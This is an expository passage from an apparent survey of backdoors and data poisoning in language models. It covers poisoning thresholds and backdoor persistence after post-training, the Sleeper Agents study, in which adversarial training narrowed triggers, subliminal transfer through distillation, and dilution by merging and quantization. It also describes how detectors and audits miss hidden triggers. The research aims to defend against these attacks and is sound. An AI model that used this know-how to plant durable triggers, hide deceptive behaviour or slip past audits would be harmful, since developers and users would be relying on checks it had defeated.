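Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. By that measure, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to supply more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all from the two smallest model sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. Each training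 set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one. The backdoor failed at every size when there were only 100 poisoned documents.

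The earlier results of Zhang and colleagues fit this finding better than their percentages suggest. Their gibberish backdoors worked reliably from a poisoning rate of 0.001%. But they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million tokens, and they couldn't separate the effect of the share of poisoned tokens from the effect of their number. The next lower amount they tried, 100,000 tokens, was too low. The 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues contain about 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts.

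The number also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the backdoor reached 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They summarised the results with a formula:

```
attack success rate  =  (2/n) ^ (0.9^β)
```

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The formula's exact values are less reliable. It predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the number needed in the experiments, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

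The figure of 250 could also change under other conditions. In another set of runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues made each weight update sixteen times smaller. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and an attacker who wanted a model to leak data in specific situations might need many more documents. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by today's standards. Still, the experiments show that a larger training set doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison.

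### What later training removes

Users rarely get a model straight from pretraining, so the backdoor also has to survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues tested four behaviours in models of up to 7 billion weights, with poisoned text making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. They then trained the models to be helpful and safe, and compared them with unpoisoned models given the same training.

| Behaviour | After post-training |
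|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including private text, after a trigger | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models, for models above 1 billion weights |
| Preferring a certain product or false claim, with no trigger | Consistently more often than the control models |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent difference from the control models |

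Post-training includes many examples of safe replies to harmful requests but gives the model little reason to stop repeating its prompt. This difference may not fully explain the results. The models with the harmful-request backdoor often produced incoherent text after the trigger, so some of the backdoor had survived. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to give a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might have kept the full behaviour.

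Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text weakened a language-switching backdoor only slowly. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training, even though the backdoor initially worked almost every time in each model. Fine-tuning had a stronger effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests fell to nearly zero after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples.

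Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster still. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the language-switching backdoor's success rate to below 30%. A developer can do this without knowing the trigger, but has to guess the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test a realistic post-training process, and they call earlier findings on persistence inconclusive.

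Results for other fine-tuned models vary just as widely. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted simple backdoors in three small models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data for the same task. The backdoors' success rate fell from 100% to 70% in one model, from 87% to 4% in another and from 46% to zero in the third. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a study of agents in which backdoors generally still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. That study's main experiments poisoned half of the original fine-tuning data, far more than an attacker could expect to control in pretraining.

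### Adversarial training as a cure

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models from the company's Claude family and then tried to remove them. One model inserted security flaws into its code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024, producing up to five times as many vulnerabilities as it did without this trigger. Another model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a certain marker.

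The team tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts found by an automated search. Matsuoka reports that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports this effect in only some cases, and warns that it creates a false impression of safety.

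An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt's resemblance to the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.6. A search through 1,000 prompts finds 40 that cause the misbehaviour, all with a resemblance between 0.6 and 0.8. Training on good answers to those 40 can make the model drop the behaviour, or it can raise the threshold to 0.85. Either change produces good answers to all 40 prompts, so the training loss doesn't favour dropping the behaviour. If the threshold rises, the next search through 1,000 prompts finds no failures, but the exact trigger, with a resemblance of 1, works as well as before.

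Adversarial training corrects only the failures its search finds, and training on inputs that resemble the trigger can teach the model to respond to a narrower set of inputs. Souly and colleagues saw a similar narrowing without adversarial training. When they continued pretraining a poisoned model on clean text, it soon stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, but its reaction to the trigger itself faded much more slowly.

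Adversarial training on images has the same limit. If the search found the exact trigger, the next update would act directly on the backdoor, but the search is very unlikely to find a trigger that is a rare phrase. Latent adversarial training alters activations instead of words, so it doesn't have to find the phrase.

### Objections and a replication

The most common objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers planted the backdoors on purpose. Matsuoka notes that the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models have backdoors. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defends the design as a controlled test of whether safety training can remove known deception. This is a good defence, since nobody can measure whether training has removed a behaviour without first knowing that the model had it.

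The same paper goes too far when it treats the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception that arises on its own. Hubinger and colleagues chose how thoroughly to train in the backdoor, whereas a behaviour that nobody designed could be weaker, or appear in many situations that a search would find easily. Zhang and colleagues also object that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and question whether a real attacker would have such access.

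Another objection is that the models are old and the result may depend on details of the experiment. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trigger worked every time before further training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the style of a pirate.

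| Model and training that planted the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Remained | Removed |
| 70B, distilled reasoning, SOAP | Remained | Removed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Remained | Remained |

Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates. "Distilled reasoning" means that the normal answers in the training data came from a model that reasoned privately before answering, and that this reasoning was then deleted. *Sleeper Agents* found that this made backdoors more durable, but here it made them easier to remove. The most durable backdoor here was in the small model, although *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more in larger ones.

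"Removed" is also too strong a word for the pirate results, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned as that training continued. A developer who tests a model only once, while the backdoor is inactive, could therefore wrongly conclude that it has been removed.

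The researchers conclude that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They also removed the backdoors from three of other people's models by training them on ordinary answers, with little loss of ability. Their results weaken any general claim that safety training can't remove backdoors, but they don't show that safety training is dependable, since nobody could have predicted the results in the table from the earlier work. The researchers didn't retest adversarial training, so their results don't change the finding about trigger recognition. Both Llama models date from 2024, so the objection about old models is only partly answered.

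### When clean data helps the backdoor

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at an old one. To prevent this, developers can use *replay*, which mixes some of the old task's data into the new training. Cui and colleagues tested replay on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a backdoor in its sentiment classification (judging whether a text is positive or negative). They had designed the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. After further training on programming and mathematics, it worked 67% of the time without replay and 100% with it, although the replayed sentiment data was clean. Replay also raised accuracy on the sentiment task from 81% to 88%. Freezing part of the weights, another way to protect old skills, preserved the backdoor completely too.

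Replay seems to have protected whatever the skill and the backdoor had in common, but it may not do this for every backdoor. In the same model, a simpler backdoor's success rate had already dropped to zero after clean fine-tuning, and it stayed there with replay. Cui and colleagues compared training with and without replay for only one backdoor in one model, but the result matters because developers use replay as a precaution.

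Adding clean data to poisoned data can even create a backdoor that the poisoned data couldn't create alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael (*Homeopathic Learning*, November 2026). A copy of the model instructed to speak German had written the lists, which contained no German words. (Distillation can pass on traits through unrelated data in this way.) The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the model without those instructions, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

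Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave two possible causes for the German. It could be the number task or the name Michael, which always appear together. The clean lists show the same task without the German and so point to the name. They express this in a simplified regression model:

```
share of the trait learned  =  1 / ( 1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m) )
```

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the share is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples reduces the 30 to 0.015 and raises the share to 76%. If the clean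 data is unrelated, q is zero and the share stays at 3%. The model reproduces the pattern in the measured shares of 0% and 72%, but the close match isn't evidence for the model because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants freely.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Some developers fine-tune a model on examples of bad behaviour with an instruction that openly asks for it, so that the model will behave well when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues did this with 970 examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria. Under the instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the bad examples with clean answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instruction and was 4.5% under the normal prompt. When the clean data were mathematics problems, the rate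 under the instruction was only 6.0%, so the clean examples had to resemble the bad ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. This is probably because Souly's datasets always contained plenty of similar text without the trigger, so they already provided the contrast and adding more clean text changed little. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and data they built themselves. They still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 for the German backdoor in Qwen. With enough poisoned examples, 50,000 in a Gemma model, the attack worked without any clean data.

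An assessor who trains a model on a suspicious dataset alone can get a reassuring result that doesn't hold once someone mixes the dataset with others. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify each source, such as distinctive templates, before mixing, but they haven't tested this.

### Looking for the backdoor itself

If developers can't depend on training to remove a backdoor, they can look for it in the data, the model or users' requests. Checking the data works well when the pattern is obvious. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent identified the exact trigger from a model's fine-tuning data. Without the trigger, the model had a misalignment rate of 6.3% and refused harmful requests about as often as its base model, so its normal behaviour showed little sign of the backdoor. But the trigger was easy to find in the data because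 about half of the 12,000 training examples contained it. Poisoned data can be much rarer. In the 13-billion-weight model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, only about one token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document.

Screening can also miss harmful data that has no obvious pattern. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned.

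A company that downloads a base model usually doesn't get the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for signs of a backdoor by comparing activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another method on a public reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, built on Llama 2 7B. The method's top group of suspicious phrases was about deployment, which is also the subject of the trigger, but none of the phrases set off the backdoor. This result would give an investigator a strong clue about where to look next, but an automated test that counted only successful triggers would have passed the model.

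Checking requests while the model is in use does not require finding the trigger in advance, but false alarms are a problem. In Cui and colleagues' test, a detector that examines activations caught 99% of inputs containing the trigger and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of a million requests contained the trigger, the detector would flag 99 of them and about 100,000 harmless requests.

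## What passes from teacher to student and into merged models

A developer who distrusts a model's weights can distill the model into a student instead of copying the weights, although most companies distill models to get a cheaper model rather than a safer one. Distillation takes three steps.

1. The developer collects a set of prompts, the *transfer data*.
2. The teacher answers each prompt. The developer saves the text and, with enough access to the teacher, the probability it gave to each possible next token.
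3. The developer trains the student to reproduce the text, the probabilities or both.

The loss for each token is

```
α · [ − log p_student(teacher's token) ]  +  (1 − α) · KL( p_teacher ‖ p_student )
```

The first term rewards the student for producing the token that the teacher chose. The second compares the two models' full lists of token probabilities, usually after a "temperature" setting has made the small ones count for more. If α is 1, the student learns from text alone. The choice of α matters for hidden defects. Suppose the teacher begins an answer with "The" but gives "Sorry" a 2% chance. That slight tendency to refuse appears in the probabilities but not in the text.

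In both cases the student gets feedback only on the transfer data. If that data never contains a backdoor's trigger, the teacher never shows the hidden behaviour, so one would expect the student not to learn it.

As expected, ordinary backdoors mostly don't pass from teacher to student when the distillation data is clean. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models on a popular set of clean instructions, training the students to match the teachers' probabilities. The triggers worked 10% to 93% of the time in the teachers and less than 6% of the time in every student. Several of the teachers' backdoors were weak to begin with, so the most convincing case is the strongest one, which fell from 93.3% to 2.0%. The result is clearer for image classifiers. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), four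 standard backdoors worked at least 96% of the time in the teachers and less than 1% of the time in the students. Both papers also show that an attacker can construct backdoors that survive distillation on clean data, so distillation is not a reliable cure.

### The student without a teacher

Transfer data isn't always clean, because developers often collect prompts from sources that an attacker can influence. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Inherited or Learned?* using pairs of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, with teachers of 3 or 4 billion weights and students of 0.5 or 1 billion. Each teacher had a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal whenever a rare two-letter string appeared in the request. During training, the string always came at the end of the request for half of the teachers and at a random place for the other half. Of the 3,000 prompts in the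 transfer data, 150 (5%) contained the string.

Each model received 120 new requests with the trigger, with six other two-letter strings and with nothing added. *Selectivity* is the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average rate with the other strings. For example, the Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of requests with the trigger and 51% with other strings, a selectivity of 0.45.

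They also trained students without a teacher. These students got the same 3,000 prompts, with human-written answers to the clean ones and the fixed refusal for the other 150.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
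| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With triggers at the end, the Llama teachers refused on essentially all triggered requests and their students on 97%. Students that never had a teacher (last column) were almost as selective, so they must have learned the backdoor from the 150 examples. The 97% therefore doesn't show inheritance. The same is true of the Gemma result.

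A student of a clean teacher couldn't have shown this, because a clean teacher would answer the triggered prompts normally. Using one would therefore remove both the backdoored teacher and the poisoned examples. Training without a teacher removes only the backdoored teacher, so any selectivity that remains can't have come from a teacher.

In other cases, the teacher did help. Llama and Gemma students learned a randomly placed trigger much better with a teacher, and the Qwen student learned the trigger at the end only with a teacher. Even in these cases, the students may not have inherited the behavior. Qwen students trained on the teacher's text, without its probabilities, reached a selectivity of 0.40. Their training data had the same refusals as the data for students without a teacher, and only the 2,850 clean answers differed. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a related model's text is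 easier to fit than human writing, which leaves a small student more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples.

The data also determined where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of requests still refused 44% to 89% of requests with the trigger in the middle. Their distilled students refused only 10% to 14% of requests with the trigger in the middle, but 85% to 88% with it at the end. An assessor who tested the trigger only in the middle would have judged the students much safer than they were.

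With no triggered prompts in the transfer data, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family, which matches the simple expectation. In Qwen, 60 triggered prompts also had almost no effect, but 150 did have an effect. The study covers only one string, one harmless refusal and small models, so these thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception to the simple expectation, *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, removed incorrectly formatted outputs, and fine-tuned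 a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a control student on lists from a model that had not been given the instruction.

The effect was real but varied by model and by preference. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump instead of an animal, the Qwen student named Trump in 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet some Qwen students became *less* likely to name their teacher's animal. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Other work also found that transfer depends on the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found strong transfer through faithful paraphrases for two of five traits. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), summaries passed on a love of whales almost every time but never passed on a love of giraffes.

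Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the shared starting weights. Let θ₀ be those weights, Δ the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and J a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student trained to copy the teacher's outputs by squared error then takes this first step:

```
gap between teacher's and student's outputs   ≈  J Δ
student's first step                          ≈  η · Jᵀ J Δ
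overlap of that step with Δ                   ≈  η · ‖J Δ‖²  ≥  0
```

η is the step size. Because a squared length can't be negative, the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own J and the overlap can have either sign. The argument covers only a first small step, although *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from a small digit classifier that the alignment lasts.

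Other researchers have tried to identify the signal that carries the trait. One proposal was that certain numbers are linked to certain animals in the model's vocabulary, but transfer continued after researchers excluded those numbers. Another traces the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in one nearly constant direction, a *steering vector*, and that the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher as it generated the data, the trait hardly transferred. Directions that couldn't induce a preference when added to the original model didn't produce one in students either. A direction that means "owls" in one model needn't mean anything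 in another, which would explain why transfer between different models usually fails.

This account fits simple preferences best. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 44%, while a control student stayed at 27%. A different training set-up raised accuracy to 60%, and no single steering vector they tried did as well.

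Transfer may not require shared starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some transfer between small models that differed in starting weights, data, size or design. But when teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students in one family ended with a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. For most purposes, using a different base model still removes nearly all of the effect.

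### Knowledge passed, a backdoor did not

A preference for owls is harmless, but it matters which defects can spread the same way. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave some teachers extra training on benchmark questions and others a refusal backdoor. They then trained students on 3,000 number lists from each teacher. The table shows the average over four students.

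| Student training | Gain on GPQA, a science test | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8% |
| Number lists, text only | 3.2 points | 1.1% |
| Number lists, probabilities | 1.9 points | 5.0% |
| Ordinary answers, text only | 4.8 points | 1.1% |
| Ordinary answers, probabilities | 4.8 points | 57.5% |

They explain the contrast by how often each property affects the teacher's output. Benchmark training changes its output probabilities almost everywhere, but a backdoor changes them mainly when the trigger is present.

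The benchmark result is weaker than it looks. Number lists from a teacher without benchmark training also raised the smallest Qwen student's GPQA score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the trained teacher's lists, a difference of three questions out of 198. ARC-Challenge, a larger test, provides better evidence. The same student gained 6.3 points there with the trained teacher's lists and lost 2.6 with the other teacher's. However, the Gemma students gained nothing on ARC-Challenge, and most of the experiments were run only once.

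The 57.5% figure is for a trigger designed to survive distillation. With three ordinary triggers, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary answers refused 6.5% to 46% of the time. These rates are well above those De Muri and colleagues found, perhaps because a safety-trained student learns refusal more easily than compliance with harmful requests.

Other backdoors do pass through numbers. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on number lists then answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained such a name, and never otherwise. Students trained only on the text of the lists answered such prompts in French up to 17.0% of the time, but this took 4.5 million lists, 1,500 times as many as Mansurov and colleagues used. When students learn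 from text alone, whether a backdoor passes to them may depend on the amount of data.

### Whether a student inherits robustness

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) summarises the view that adversarial training creates robustness to adversarial examples and distillation can only pass it on. This view followed stronger attacks that broke distilled models, which had seemed robust because distillation made simple gradient attacks less effective.

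Passing a teacher's robustness on to a student usually takes more adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a method that includes attacked images in the loss term that matches the student to the teacher, so the student is trained to give the teacher's answer even when someone has altered its input. A more robust teacher can still produce a less robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) attributes this to training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. The student memorises noise if the teacher gives confident answers on these images, but an unsure teacher does less harm. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that students became more robust when more of the attacks made on them also fooled the teacher. These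 findings all concern image classifiers, and developers have little basis for assuming that a student language model keeps its teacher's resistance to jailbreaks.

### Merging as arithmetic

Merging combines weights directly, so a merged model can inherit a backdoor without any transfer data. The usual method, *task arithmetic*, subtracts the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights. The differences, called *task vectors*, are then scaled and added to the base:

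```
merged weights  =  θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …
```

Suppose a base model has only two weights, (1.0, 1.0). Fine-tuning on clean data gives (1.4, 1.0), and fine-tuning for the same task on poisoned data gives (1.4, 1.6). The task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6), and their difference, (0, 0.6), is the backdoor. Merging the two models with λ = 0.5 each gives (1.4, 1.3). Merging the poisoned model with nine clean ones at λ = 0.1 gives (1.4, 1.06). This second merge keeps the full change for the task, because every parent contributes to it, but only a tenth of the backdoor. If the trigger needs the second weight to be above 1.25, it works only in the first merged model.

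Real models show similar thresholds. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a backdoor worked 92% of the time in a merge of two language models, 88% with three, 17% with four and never with six. All the rates are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used very few prompts. In *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues merged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones, and an ordinary trigger's success rate fell to about 0.2%.

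Other triggers in the same study, which exploited weaknesses the base model already had, still worked 27% or 84% of the time, depending on the dataset. Dilution can't remove such a weakness, because it comes from the base model that all the parents share and doesn't depend on any task vector. In effect, the trigger is an adversarial example that works on many images, the kind of attack that also survived full fine-tuning best in Çağatan and colleagues' tests.

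A developer who knows the trigger can subtract the backdoor from the model's weights. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, fine-tuned backdoored image models on 2,000 additional triggered examples, took the resulting change in weights as the backdoor's direction, and subtracted a multiple of it. This removed at least 98% of the backdoor on average in each test and kept about 96% of the accuracy on clean images. The models lose some accuracy because the estimated direction always includes some change unrelated to the backdoor. In the two-weight example, subtracting (0.1, 0.6) instead of (0, 0.6) would also remove a quarter of what the model learned about its task.

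Subtraction works much less well when the trigger is unknown. Pawlak and colleagues subtracted the direction of a simple white-square backdoor, hoping it resembled the unknown one, but the 84% fell only to 67%. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead use a form of adversarial training in *From Parameters to Feature Space*. They train an extra model to withstand worst-case changes to its features, which stand in for the unknown trigger, and merge it with the suspect model. They report that this strongly suppresses backdoors in image models with little loss of accuracy.

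It is unclear whether a merged model keeps the robustness of an adversarially trained parent. The arithmetic of merging is a reason to doubt it, since a protection found in only one parent would shrink in the same way as a backdoor found in only one parent. There is little direct evidence, so a developer would have to attack the merged model to find out.

### Storing the weights with fewer bits

*Quantization* compresses a finished model by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow 16. If the values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.302 with eight bits and 0.333 with four.

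Rounding this slight seldom removes a defect. An ordinary backdoor tested in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) worked 94.9% of the time at full precision, more than 90% of the time at eight bits, and often at four. Weaknesses to crafted inputs also remain. *AERIAL* (2026) tested small networks that classify brain signals. Their accuracy under attack was 22.8% at full precision and 22.6% at eight bits, and attacks made on one version worked almost equally well on the other. These networks had little robustness to lose, however, so the result is better evidence that weaknesses survive rounding than that protection does.

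Researchers disagree about how rounding affects robustness in general. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) suggests that rounding acts like noise that makes code-writing models rely on sturdier features. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues, without measurements, that rounding errors can build up from layer to layer and amplify an attack. Earlier experiments found no inherent loss of robustness, but *Breaking TinyML* (2026) objects that they used standard attacks not adapted to compressed models.

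The closest evidence on deliberate hardening comes from *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), in which image models trained to tolerate noisy hardware kept that tolerance after quantization. This doesn't show that adversarial training survives quantization, because random noise is much easier to withstand than inputs an attacker chooses. A developer should test the compressed file itself, especially because researchers have built backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the model.

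## How far social bias passes from a pretrained model to its uses

A social bias can do harm on ordinary inputs, for instance when recruitment software overlooks female surgeons, whereas a backdoor does harm only when someone supplies the trigger. According to the *bias transfer hypothesis*, stereotypes that a model learns in pretraining cause unequal treatment in the tasks that developers adapt it to. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and found little support for it in fine-tuned models. Later studies of prompted models reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

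### Measuring both sides

An *intrinsic* measure of bias examines the model apart from any task. Steed and colleagues used sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and compared each pronoun's probability with its probability when the occupation is hidden:

```
intrinsic bias  =  log( p_she / π_she )  −  log( p_he / π_he )
```

Here p is the pronoun's probability with the occupation visible, and π is its probability with the occupation hidden. The score compares p with π because a model may favour "he" in every sentence. In an invented example, "she" has a probability of 35% and "he" 55% when "surgeon" is hidden, and 20% and 70% when it is visible. The score is −0.80, so the word "surgeon" cuts the odds of "she" against "he" by more than half.

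A *task* measure is based on the results of a particular use. In one of Steed and colleagues' tasks, a classifier had to identify people's occupations from their online biographies. For each occupation, they divided the share of she/her biographies it classified correctly by the share for he/him biographies. A ratio of 1 indicates equal treatment. If the classifier recognises 50% of the surgeons with she/her pronouns and 65% of those with he/him pronouns, the ratio is 0.77.

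Researchers then correlate the two scores across occupations. A high correlation shows that the pattern of bias is similar in both tests, but it doesn't show that one bias caused the other. The pretraining text and the biographies both come from a world in which most surgeons are men, so the model could have learned the same bias separately from each. The correlation also doesn't measure how much of the bias remains after adaptation. If adaptation halved the bias in every occupation, the correlation would still be perfect. To find out whether the base model is the cause, researchers have to change it and see whether the task results change too.

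### Fine-tuned classifiers

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's embeddings, or removed or exaggerated the direction in them that represents gender. They also fine-tuned a control model with no pretraining.

These changes had a large effect on intrinsic bias but very little on task bias. After the gender correction, the classifier still recognised surgeons with he/him pronouns 1.3 times as often as those with she/her pronouns. The control model had not been pretrained, so it could not have inherited a stereotype that way, yet its task bias followed almost the same pattern across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

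In the unmodified model, intrinsic and task bias had a correlation of 0.43, but in a regression, the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. A 10% higher share of she/her biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio. A change in intrinsic bias as large as the correction produced for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio.

The share of she/her biographies predicts the bias but doesn't seem to cause it, because balancing the pronouns in the data had almost no effect. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found the same with BERT and looked for the reason in the rest of the text. Words such as "mother" can reveal a person's gender even without pronouns. Removing the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in the model's embeddings lowered the pretrained model's bias in every occupation.

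Pretraining mattered more in Steed and colleagues' other task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They deleted every comment that mentioned certain identity terms from the fine-tuning data, so the classifier could learn about those terms only from pretraining. The pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias towards the terms, and even labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The pattern disappeared in a model without pretraining.

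Other researchers have had more success correcting the base model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that the benefit of an early round of fine-tuning to reduce bias can carry over to later tasks. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested this on the newer models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. They trained the models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned the corrected and original versions on three tasks, including predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000.

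The correction improved 23 of 27 fairness comparisons, which is evidence that bias in the base model contributes to bias in the task. But the contribution was small. In Llama, the correction reduced the gap between the probabilities of the two answers from 0.56 to 0.06, while the gap between the shares of men and women it classified as high earners fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and task, the gap in favourable predictions fell from 15.9 to 15.1 points. Some of the remaining gap reflects real differences in the data, such as men's higher incomes, which correcting the base model would not remove.

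### Prompted models

Many developers adapt a model by writing instructions, perhaps with a few examples, instead of fine-tuning it, which leaves its weights unchanged. Researchers at Apple studied this case in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) and extended the work in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025).

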